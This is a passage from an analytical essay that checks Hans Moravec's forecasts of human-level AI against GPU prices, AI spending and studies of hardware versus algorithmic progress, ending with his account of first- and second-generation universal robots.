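David Villa challenged this assumption in April 1998, in the same round of commentary as Hanson. He thought a $20 million attempt at human-level intelligence would be worth making just to prove it was possible, since serious thinkers such as Roger Penrose doubted it. Governments had spent far more to test competing theories of particle physics. Villa also suggested that if $20 million could produce a machine close to human intelligence, $30 or $40 million might produce one that exceeded it. That machine could then help to build better and cheaper successors.

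Moravec replied that physicists had not always had such support. Before the Second World War, atomic physics was an eccentric, poorly funded interest, and only the atomic bomb made governments care about it. Nobody outside a small circle expected anything comparable from AI. He thought the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because "buying the computer creates the need to keep it fed". AI had attracted national funding in the 1960s for automatic translation, the management of nuclear war and, in the Soviet Union, economic planning, but computers were then so weak that even those sums could not buy enough computing power.

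Moravec's main argument was that computer power grows exponentially with time, whereas money buys "merely linear increases". He preferred working patiently towards AI around 2020 to campaigning for a crash project that "might, possibly, bring it a few years sooner".

Moravec was right about Villa's budget. If $20 million bought about 3 million MIPS, $40 million would buy about 6 million, far short of 100 million. The full 100 million would have cost more than $600 million, in line with Moravec's guess.

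His point about linear growth is less convincing, because a budget can grow by a very large factor. A project that spends *k* times as much on its computer gets the same power as one that waits for log2(*k*) doublings. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $1 billion is therefore equivalent to waiting 20 to 40 years.

| Price of one computer | Compared with $1,000 | Doublings gained | Years gained, doubling every year | Years gained, doubling every two years |
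|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 times | 3.3 | 3 | 7 |
| $1 million | 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10 | 20 |
| $20 million | 20,000 times | 14.3 | 14 | 29 |
| $1 billion | 1 million times | 19.9 | 20 | 40 |

The table is based on the assumption that a larger budget buys proportionally more useful computing, but Moravec had found that it often did not. In 1992 he tried to run his robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a supercomputer with 4,096 small processors. The processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

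Even so, "a few years" is much too low an estimate for the hardware. By Moravec's own figures, $600 million in 1998 would have bought the power he expected in a home computer just before 2030. His caution is easier to defend if finding the programs was the slower part, since a handful of researchers with an enormous computer would still have had to find them by trial and error.

### When $1,000 bought 10^14 operations a second

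Comparing the forecast with what happened requires adjusting for inflation and choosing a numerical precision. By the consumer price index that the Minneapolis Fed publishes, $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,540 in 2018 and $1,975 in 2025. Precision matters because a chip can process more numbers per second if they are shorter and less exact.

The closest modern equivalent of Moravec's instructions is 32-bit arithmetic, which handles whole numbers up to about four billion. A 16-bit floating-point number has about three significant digits, which is enough for much of the work of artificial neural networks. The table compares the speeds of two NVIDIA consumer graphics cards at both kinds of arithmetic, using the company's specifications. Speeds are theoretical peaks in trillions of operations per second, and Moravec's target on this scale is 100.

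| Card | Launch | Launch price | Price in 1998 dollars | 32-bit speed | 16-bit matrix speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $1,199 | about $780 | 14.2 | 113.8 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | about $1,010 | 104.8 | 419 |

On the looser measure, computers reached Moravec's threshold in 2018. The price in the table is for NVIDIA's own version of the RTX 2080 Ti, but AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 20 Series* (2018) also listed a slightly slower version at $999. That left more than $500 of the 2018 budget for the rest of the computer. The card's 16-bit speed comes from specialised circuits that multiply grids of numbers, the main operation in neural networks. That speed halves if the card adds up the results at 32-bit precision, as some programs require.

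On the stricter measure the date is 2025. TechPowerUp (2025) gave the RTX 5090's launch price as $1,999, almost exactly $1,000 in 1998 money, though this covers the card alone. According to NVIDIA, the card has 21,760 arithmetic units running at 2.4 billion cycles a second. Each unit can multiply and add in one cycle, which counts as two operations:

21,760 units × 2.407 billion cycles per second × 2 operations = 104.8 trillion operations per second

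If a combined multiplication and addition counts as one instruction, the card's figure is about 52 trillion, one doubling short of Moravec's estimate for the brain. That gap is well within the estimate's uncertainty.

His forecast of "before 2030" therefore holds up well for computing speed. By 1998, the power available to AI programs on personal computers had reached about 500 MIPS, 17.6 doublings short of the scale of a brain. Reaching that scale by 2018 meant doubling about every 14 months, and by 2025 about every 18 months. Both rates are slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s, but faster than the doubling every 25 months that his timetable for the four generations required.

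The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes of memory, about one three-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain. By his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, that is far too little for its speed. He wrote that machines with this imbalance seem fast but are "unnecessarily limited to small programs". A computer can store more data outside the card, but it has to move the data to the card before the card can work on it.

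The machines that reached his target were also more specialised than he had expected. In the 1998 commentary alongside Hanson, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen questioned the assumption that the cheap machine would be a general-purpose computer. He proposed adding reprogrammable chips to an ordinary high-end desktop, and guessed that less than $6,000 worth could match Deep Blue's power without being limited to chess. Moravec accepted that special hardware, such as graphics hardware, sometimes helped, but he thought the advantage might be fleeting because ordinary processors were already replacing special modem chips. Graphics hardware kept its advantage, however. Its makers turned it into a programmable machine for parallel arithmetic, and it reached 10^14 operations a second at a consumer price.

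### Prices since 2018

Judging by these two cards, progress has been slower than Moravec's curve. After inflation, 32-bit speed per dollar rose 5.7-fold between the two launches, doubling every two and a half years. At 16 bits it rose only 2.8-fold, doubling about every four years, because the 2018 card already had the special matrix circuits.

Prices then rose sharply in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reported a median price of $4,299 for the card in June 2026, and $6,500 to $9,500 from third-party sellers by mid-September. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices for graphics cards in general had risen 35% in three months. An ordinary buyer can therefore no longer get 10^14 operations a second at 32 bits for anything close to $1,000 in 1998 money. At 16 bits the card is fast enough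 that, even at $6,500, the price per 10^14 operations a second is about $1,550, still below the inflation-adjusted threshold.

Companies that buy chips for data centres have seen steadier gains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. To compare chips that work at different precisions, it multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. After inflation, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

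Price-performance grew unevenly even here, rising only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The average over a longer period is similar. NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 5.2 doublings, in about nine years.

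Epoch AI's average for AI chips in late 2025 is 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. At that rate, $1,975 buys about 1.7 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. In early 2023 the same sum bought about 0.7 × 10^14, so the average AI chip passed Moravec's threshold between those dates, several years after the best-value gaming card did. These figures cover the chip but not the server around it, and they use peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

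### How spending outgrew the price curve

Moravec assumed a roughly fixed budget for each machine, so progress had to come from falling prices. Since 2020, most of the growth in the largest AI projects has come from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. With a constant budget and prices falling at the recent rate, the same increase would have taken about 23 years.

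The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. That is 1.8 doublings, as much as a company would gain by waiting three years for better chips. The remaining growth in training compute is about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.49-fold annual improvement in price-performance. The match is only approximate because the estimates cover different periods and developers have also lengthened their training runs.

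Higher spending also accounts for most of the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending in 2025 dollars rose 16-fold, or four doublings, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, or 1.3 doublings. The computing power sold each quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, and three quarters of the doublings came from spending.

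This pace has slowed but is still much faster than the improvement in price-performance. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the site can perform about 1.5 × 10^21, or 15 million times Moravec's figure for the brain. At the GB300's price-performance, that much computing power would cost about $17 billion.

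Moravec told Villa that if mass-market utility robots took off, market forces would generate investment "dwarfing any government program". He was right that commercial investment could far exceed spending on the crash project they were discussing. But the money went to language models running in data centres, not to robots that did physical work, as he had expected.

### One training run and many copies

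Moravec's wage comparison sets the cost of one artificial human against the cost of one real one. The comparison works if each machine needs its own expensive computer both to learn and to work. It breaks down if a company can train a program once and then copy it. If training costs *T*, the company runs *N* copies that each do one person's work, and each copy needs hardware costing *R*, then

cost per artificial worker = *T*/*N* + *R*

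If a training run costs $1 billion and a million copies of the resulting worker are in use, training adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy. A developer that expects enough customers can therefore go ahead with training long before a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000.

The hardware for each copy still has to be cheap enough, so Moravec's threshold remains relevant to *R*. In his discussion with Hanson, Moravec imagined ten researchers using supercomputers that cost $10 million a year each. They might achieve full AI in 14 years, but the public would wait several more years for it, since few jobs are worth $10 million a year. This further delay follows if running the finished program takes as much computing power as developing it.

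Running costs have fallen much faster than hardware prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests of language models falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Chips that improve by 49% a year can explain only a small part of this, so most of it must come from other changes, such as more efficient models and software or lower profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the progress in top scores has depended on more expensive models, so a developer can spend more each year on the best available system even as last year's abilities become cheap.

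Moravec had anticipated the separation of training from use. In the same 1998 paper that set the $1,000 threshold, he pointed out that animals have to learn individually, while one machine can copy what another has learned. Developers had trained the text and speech programs of the day over months or years, but each customer's copy came already trained. He expected robot makers to do the same with large computers at the factory, perhaps supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot. These would process huge sets of examples under human supervision, and the makers would copy the results into large numbers of robots with modest processors.

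Moravec did not apply this idea to his economics. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own is about ten doublings ahead, so it would reach the power of a brain 10 to 20 years earlier. Its cost would be spread over every robot sold, so the objection to using a $20 million machine for one artificial human would no longer apply to training.

The speed gap between training and consumer hardware has since grown far beyond a factor of 1,000. At 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 has about 3.6 million times the peak speed of a single RTX 5090. A robot that carries its own computer still needs one near Moravec's price, with enough memory to hold the model trained on the larger machine.

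## Whether machine ability follows computing power

For decades Moravec argued that researchers will find the programs for human-level robots fairly soon after the hardware is fast enough, but his 1976 version of this claim differs from his 1998 version.

Moravec's earlier claim was that AI needed a threshold level of computing power, an idea he expressed as "With enough power anything will fly". He wrote that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" but that computers were too slow to run them. Researchers therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. With a million times more power, they could run the crude methods, compare them by experiment and improve the ones that worked.

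He also argued from the difficulty of design. The number of combinations a designer must check to find the best arrangement of components grows exponentially with the number of components. Working in stages is far quicker, but the result wastes components. Suppose each extra component doubles the number of combinations. Arranging 40 components at once takes about a trillion checks (2^40), whereas arranging four groups of ten takes about 4,000 (4 × 2^10), plus a few more to fit the groups together. Computing power can replace ingenuity in the same way, because a wasteful program is much easier to find than an efficient one.

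In 1998 Moravec claimed that AI tends to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers does. If so, AI should improve visibly as computing power grows, whereas a threshold of computing power would allow for decades of failure followed by sudden success.

Either claim can mean that computing power is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it is the pacing factor. If it is only necessary, human-level robots cannot arrive before the hardware does, but they could arrive centuries later. If it is sufficient, existing ideas are enough and the robots should follow the hardware almost at once. If it is the pacing factor, it is the ingredient in shortest supply, so progress speeds up or slows down with it even though other ingredients matter too. Moravec's timetable, which puts the robots ten to twenty years after the hardware, depends on this last reading.

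### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec acknowledged in 1976 that AI's results were "embarrassingly sparse", even though computers had become ten times better every five years since the 1950s. He explained at the time that the machines were still far below the threshold of computing power that intelligence requires.

In 1998 Moravec added that AI researchers had never received most of the improvement in computing power. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. The growth figure fits the doubling times he gave elsewhere, since ten doublings from 1960 to 1980 and nearly seven in the 1980s give a factor of about 100,000.

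Shrinking budgets offset the gains, and Moravec traced the cuts to politics. The first AI centres had some of the largest computers of their day because governments hoped for practical results. The early programs had disappointed their sponsors by 1960, but some funding continued as insurance against another surprise like the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Support for military-related research then fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War. Laboratories used computers that ran at just under 1 MIPS for most of the 1970s, and in the 1980s more research groups competed for modest equipment funds.

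A single researcher often had much less than 1 MIPS. In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated that sharing the laboratory's computer left each user about a tenth of its power. Writing in a convenient programming language reduced that by another factor of ten. An interpreter, which translates a program as it runs, could leave the user with a thousandth of the machine's power.

By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer provided 1 MIPS, so researchers had no reason to buy anything weaker. The power available to individual AI programs then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

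This history rebuts the complaint that AI had failed despite a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing power, but it is weaker evidence that hardware determines how fast AI advances. Any progress during the stall must have come from better programs, and nobody knows what the researchers of 1975 would have done with a machine from 1998.

### Vision, speech and chess

For direct evidence, Moravec looked at tasks that programs became able to do with more computing power. His longest series of these tasks came from computer vision.

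| Computing power | What vision programs could do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional map of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The bottom row is inferred from programs of the time, which could find objects in clutter but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work would take about 3.6 seconds.

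Programs for reading text and for recognising speech had followed a similar path. At 10 MIPS, text readers relied on features of letters that programmers had defined by hand. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry. Sphinx II had also learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so its ability depended on collecting those recordings as well as on having enough computing power to use them.

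Chess is Moravec's best evidence because it avoided the stall in computing power. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, so chess offers a rough comparison with the rest of AI. Between 1956 and 1997, the best programs' ratings rose from about 800 to over 2,700, while the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-million-fold. That is about 80 rating points for each doubling in the number of sequences. Moravec also credited better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and "a handful of good ideas".

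One of his examples supports both sides. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have needed nearly five years at 1 MIPS, so faster hardware clearly helped. But the whole run took only about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which Moravec's brain-equivalent computer would carry out in a second and a half. With a suitable program, a machine had done a task that defeated human experts using a tiny fraction of the computing power he assigned to a person.

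### McCarthy's reply to the 1976 essay

John McCarthy objected within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would necessarily produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

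McCarthy thus denied that computing power was sufficient for AI and doubted that a large increase was necessary. He was more open to the idea that computing power determined how fast AI advanced, since he allowed that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power".

McCarthy's best argument was that if a method works and lacks only speed, a researcher can run it slowly and show the result. By Moravec's own estimates, the laboratory's PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does. Its successor, the KL-10, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate his brute-force solution to vision. McCarthy called the claim that such solutions were known "simply false".

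This is a strong objection to the threshold claim, because a slow demonstration would have been possible if the programs had existed. It is a weaker objection to the idea of a pacing factor. Researchers have to find a vision program by trying many variations, and a thousand trials on one picture each would have taken the KL-10 a year. A machine a million times faster would finish them in about half a minute. A single nine-hour run cannot replace this kind of experimenting, which the essay had already argued for.

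### The objections of Hanson and Duch

In March 1998 Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, asked whose computer supposedly determined how fast AI advanced. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, Hanson argued, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the most powerful computer available to anyone in the field, Moravec needed to show that this machine's power had also stayed near 1 MIPS.

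Moravec replied that the field had gone without supercomputers mainly because it could never afford them, and to a lesser extent because McCarthy and others had taught their students that such machines were unnecessary. Laboratories had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these usually took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Giving all the field's equipment to 1% of its sites would have multiplied the computing power of each remaining site by 100, putting it about seven years ahead. He thought the political backlash would then have cut funding by 90%.

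As Hanson pointed out, even this would leave the surviving 1% with ten times their original computing power, so by Moravec's logic AI should still advance faster. Moravec conceded that in extreme cases "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but maintained that under 1998 conditions computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". This claim is more believable than the general rule in his paper but harder to test, because it applies only while the balance between people and machines stays roughly as it was.

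Hanson's other objection was that Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, the fields where hardware was most likely to matter. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they expected processor speed to limit them, and had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec answered that most human common sense is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also set the pace for gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need far more experiments and data, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would supply them.

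The computational neuroscientist Włodzisław Duch had defended Moravec's brain estimate against the microtubule objection, but the emphasis on speed surprised him. The "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and little had come of it. Duch thought the right structure was necessary as well as speed. He argued that a chess program needs a fairly simple structure, Go a more complex one, and everyday thinking a much more complex one. Programs also had to represent knowledge, space and time, and might need a body.

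Moravec replied by asking, "Could a mouse achieve human intelligence?" A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, whereas the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak. The comparison makes it plausible that intelligence requires size, but not that size is enough. Moravec himself noted in a 1976 essay that elephants and sperm whales have larger brains than people.

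### A thousand researchers or ten

In late March 1998, during his exchange with Hanson, Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a fully supported workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that there are 1,000 researchers with 100 MIPS each, and that human-level AI requires 10^8 MIPS. He also assumed that the price of computing halves every year. The required millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so the researchers succeed in about year 20. If each researcher has *k* times the standard computer, they reach the necessary power log2(*k*) years sooner.

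| Researchers | Computing power each | Year in which the power is enough | Researcher-years worked by then | Salaries saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard | 20 | 20,000 | None |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 | 9,500 | $50 million |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 | 2,125 | $87.5 million |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | 140 | $99 million |

Moravec wrote that the money from dismissing researchers would buy more computing power for the rest, but in his figures he redistributes only the $100 million computing budget and leaves the saved salaries unspent. If the last ten researchers had the full $200 million a year, less $1 million for their own pay, each would have 199 times the standard computing power, and they would have enough power about a year earlier.

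He did not expect the ten to succeed. He saw AI as a repeat of the evolution of natural intelligence, which had needed a vast number of trials, and he thought ten people could not carry out enough trials in 14 years. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

Larger computers would not make up for having fewer people. Every row of the table assumes the same total computing each year, and that amount doubles annually, so the cumulative total up to year 14 is only about one sixty-fourth of the total up to year 20. The ten people would therefore run fewer experiments even if machine time were the only limit.

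Hanson replied that the model lacked a production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers achieves with a given amount of computing. With that formula and an estimate of how many trials AI needs, one could work out the best mix of researchers and computing. He added that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research, then hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

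Moravec predicted that competition would lead developers to look for the best trade-off "between faster typewriters and more monkeys", meaning computers and people. AI companies have since increased both. Their spending on chips has grown faster than chip prices have fallen, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that AI laboratories' staff has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. Because computing power and staff have grown together, it is harder to tell which determines the pace of progress.

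### Old chess programs on new computers

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and software in chess, because old programs can run on new computers and new programs on old ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed two experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* One measures how little computing power a new program needs to beat an old program running on hardware from the old program's time. The other measures how much computing power an old program needs to compete with a new one running on modern hardware. The results can differ widely, because programmers write for the computers they expect people to use.

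In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited how many positions the modern chess program Stockfish 8 could examine, to imitate a slower computer, and matched the results to historical machines. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level, a rating of 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with an Intel 486 chip from 1994 could run at about 70 MIPS.

Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for the same standard of play, about 44,000 times Hippke's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Moravec converted the speed of special chess chips into the instructions an ordinary program of the time would need, while Hippke left memory unchanged, which makes the old machines look more capable than they were. Hippke himself estimated that better programs were worth roughly a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

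Even so, the result undermines Moravec's use of chess to check his brain estimate. He had found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. If 68 MIPS is enough to match Kasparov, the same reasoning gives an efficiency of about one in 1.5 million. The first machine to do a task may have far more computing power than the task requires.

In 2021 Hippke tried the second kind of experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older program needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. Hippke, who worked from ratings, credited software with 50 to 70% of the improvement. He tested only games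 of 30 seconds or less.

In chess, the field that best supported Moravec in 1998, better programs have recently mattered at least as much as better hardware. But better hardware also helps developers improve the programs. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and faster computers can play more test games. The program that would have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 desktop was developed using much later machines.

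### Computing power and performance in other fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) looks for the same relationship in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Moravec had named oil exploration as one of the few fields that could always afford the largest computers. Computing power accounts for 49 to 94% of the improvement across the five, but each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If ten times the power improves a forecast by one unit, a second unit takes a hundred times the original power.

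This supports Moravec's claim as long as computing power keeps growing exponentially, since steady doubling then brings steady progress. If that growth slowed, progress would slow significantly too. The percentages measure a statistical association, and better methods tend to arrive in the same years as better computers, so the share due to hardware alone may be lower.

Studies of language models usually measure the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, whereas Moravec's MIPS measure the speed of the machine that runs it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the ability of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. After allowing for a model's developer and release date, ten times as much training computation would raise its score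 from 50% to about 69%.

Computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, but only 32% of the variation among all 809 models. Two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they used computation. Over the period, the computation used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold, or 12 doublings. Improvements shared across the industry were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation, or about three doublings. Better methods mattered far more below the frontier, where major developers needed only a fiftieth as much computation to reach a modest fixed score.

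The share that Mertens and colleagues attribute to computation also includes much of the effect of data. They calculated training computation by multiplying the number of adjustable values in a model by the amount of text it was trained on, then by six. Training a model on twice as much text therefore counts as using twice as much computation. Hanson had asked about this difference between processing power and accumulated knowledge.

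### Whether better algorithms depend on scale

An influential 2024 estimate suggested that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If those gains had been available to everyone at any scale, software would have been a powerful source of progress independent of computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the gains came from.

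They trained small models with and without particular innovations, and measured how much computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the innovations used together achieved a factor of only 7.9. Even with other innovations from published studies included, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

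They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8 times at one level of accuracy to 29 times at a stricter one. Such an advantage can keep growing if the new design improves faster with computation than the old one. Suppose the old design's avoidable error is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the training computation, and the new design's is proportional to C^(−b), with b larger than a. To match the old design's error at computation C, the new one needs computation proportional to C^(a/b), so its advantage grows as C^(1 − a/b).

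Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured trends to the training runs of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of about 3,360.

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| The other innovations they counted | 2.6 times | No |

Measured in doublings, 88% of the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. At about 10^16 operations, a very small training run by modern standards, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that hardware gave a 32-fold gain over ten years.

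This supports Moravec's explanation of the stall. If the best methods show their advantage only on large machines, researchers with small machines cannot tell which methods are best. They may reject a design that would perform best at a larger scale. Thirty years at 1 MIPS would then have held back the discovery of good programs as well as their use.

However, a serious weakness of this evidence is that the experiments used training runs of around 10^17 operations, while the headline figure applies to runs about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slopes would change that figure a great deal, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models that companies have released, assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale because there was too little data to test this.

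The direction of cause is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithms have mainly helped large training runs, but suggests that developers may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of computing, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The stall is a discouraging precedent for this, since AI researchers worked with nearly fixed computing for three decades. However, there were far fewer of them than there are now, and 1 MIPS may have been too little for any approach to work.

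Estimates of the pace of software progress remain very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* puts the part of software progress that does not depend on scale at only about 9% a year.

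Better data may explain much of the rest. The Epoch AI essay points out that developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected and often artificial text, and that abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares model designs and public datasets from 2019 onwards. On the simplest reading of their result, which they call naive, better data mattered much more than better models.

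Hanson was therefore right to treat knowledge as a separate requirement. Language-model developers could get much of it from existing text, but there is no comparable record of physical skills for robots to learn from.

### Necessary, sufficient or the pacing factor

How much computing power a task needs depends on what programmers know. The chess results show that better programs can cut the amount needed for one task by a factor of hundreds or more. Hippke expected such savings to run out, because a very slow machine can do little with any program. No one has found where that limit lies for human-level intelligence, so Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second may be more than robots eventually need.

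The case that computing power is sufficient is much weaker. In a comment reproduced in Willison (2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The field seemed to lack better ideas. By Moravec's estimate, the largest supercomputers had by then been powerful enough to match a brain for several years.

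Karpathy's view changed with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its developers had shown that the same kind of program improved at many practical tasks just by being made larger. After that, he wrote, he would have known exactly what to do with ten times the computing power, and better algorithms had become "a bonus, not a necessity", though possibly not forever. His account supports Moravec's idea that computing power sets the pace for the years after GPT-3, but not for the period just before the rise of modern neural networks, so the scarcest ingredient can change within a decade.

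Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, goes further in *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025). He used to design computer vision programs at Oxford. In early 2021, a simpler system trained with far more computation overtook the specialised designs he had spent months on. He then discovered Moravec's essays, and now calls their central idea the "Compute Theory of Everything". He considers the 1998 sentence about AI keeping pace with hardware one of the most consequential in the literature, and expects the much larger computers now on order to bring further large gains.

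Albanie's experience is telling because he had good reason to want the opposite result, and because Moravec drew his first evidence from the same field, computer vision. It is still one person's account of a field where scaling worked. The essay does not address how much of the improvement came from data, or why computing power seemed less important to Karpathy in 2011. *The compute theory of everything* (2026), a reply on the blog New Savanna, agrees that computing power is necessary but argues that it is not sufficient. Some problems, it argues, suit parallel pattern recognition and others suit step-by-step symbol manipulation, so a system needs both and must be able to choose between them. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that uses a neural network to judge positions and a conventional search to explore moves.

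## The four generations of universal robots

Each of Moravec's four generations adds a new mental ability. In 1991 he illustrated the first three with a robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff.

### First generation: a fixed program

Moravec wanted the first universal robot to drive over flat floors, cope with stairs and rough ground, find nearby objects and handle most of them, though he expected it to have "the personality of a washing machine". Laboratories already had rough versions of the parts. Hitachi had a base with five steerable wheels on telescoping legs, which climbed stairs by lifting one wheel at a time. A three-fingered hand at MIT could hold and turn bolts and eggs. Moravec thought the main thing missing was a computer about a thousand times faster.

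Each job needs its own application program, which amounts to "do step A, then B, then C". An owner might have one program for cooking and others for cleaning bathrooms or weeding the lawn. The programmers have to foresee everything that could go wrong, even though they have never seen the owner's kitchen. If the robot's elbow hits something while chopping, the program carries on, and the robot hits it again the next time. The owner can only find the robot another place to work or ask the software company for a fix.

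### Second generation: learning from reward and penalty

A second-generation program offers alternatives at every step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left in the Stroganoff example. Each alternative has a weight, a number for how desirable it is. "Pain" programs detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of the alternatives the robot has just used. "Pleasure" programs raise the weights when the robot finishes a task efficiently or has well-charged batteries. A robot that repeatedly bumps its elbow while chopping will therefore switch to its other hand.

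An owner could also train the robot if its makers programmed it to register pleasure at the word "good" and pain at the word "bad". Moravec compared this to training a small mammal. He expected each robot to develop a distinct character from its mix of signals and surroundings.

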